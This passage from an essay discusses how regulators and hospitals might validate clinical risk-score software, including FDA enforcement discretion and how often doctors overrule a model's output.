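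A urologist who reads a model's label carefully still cannot learn from it whether the model underestimates risk among the men in their own clinic. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA leaves validation to developers and hospitals and does not plan to check whether they have done it.

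The SCHUFA test has the advantage of depending on how people use a score, whatever its developer intended. But heavy reliance is not always a mistake, since a decision curve shows a model's benefit when doctors always follow it. A hospital could leave its patients worse off if it encouraged doctors to overrule an accurate model just to show that they were still making the decisions.

It would be more useful to know how often doctors overrule the software when it is right and when it is wrong. A regulator could then ask for stronger evidence of accuracy where doctors nearly always follow the output, and accept weaker evidence where they treat it as one fact among many. Hospitals would have to record what the software displayed, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Even then, they could not always tell whether the software was right, because records do not show what would have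 happened if the doctor had chosen differently.
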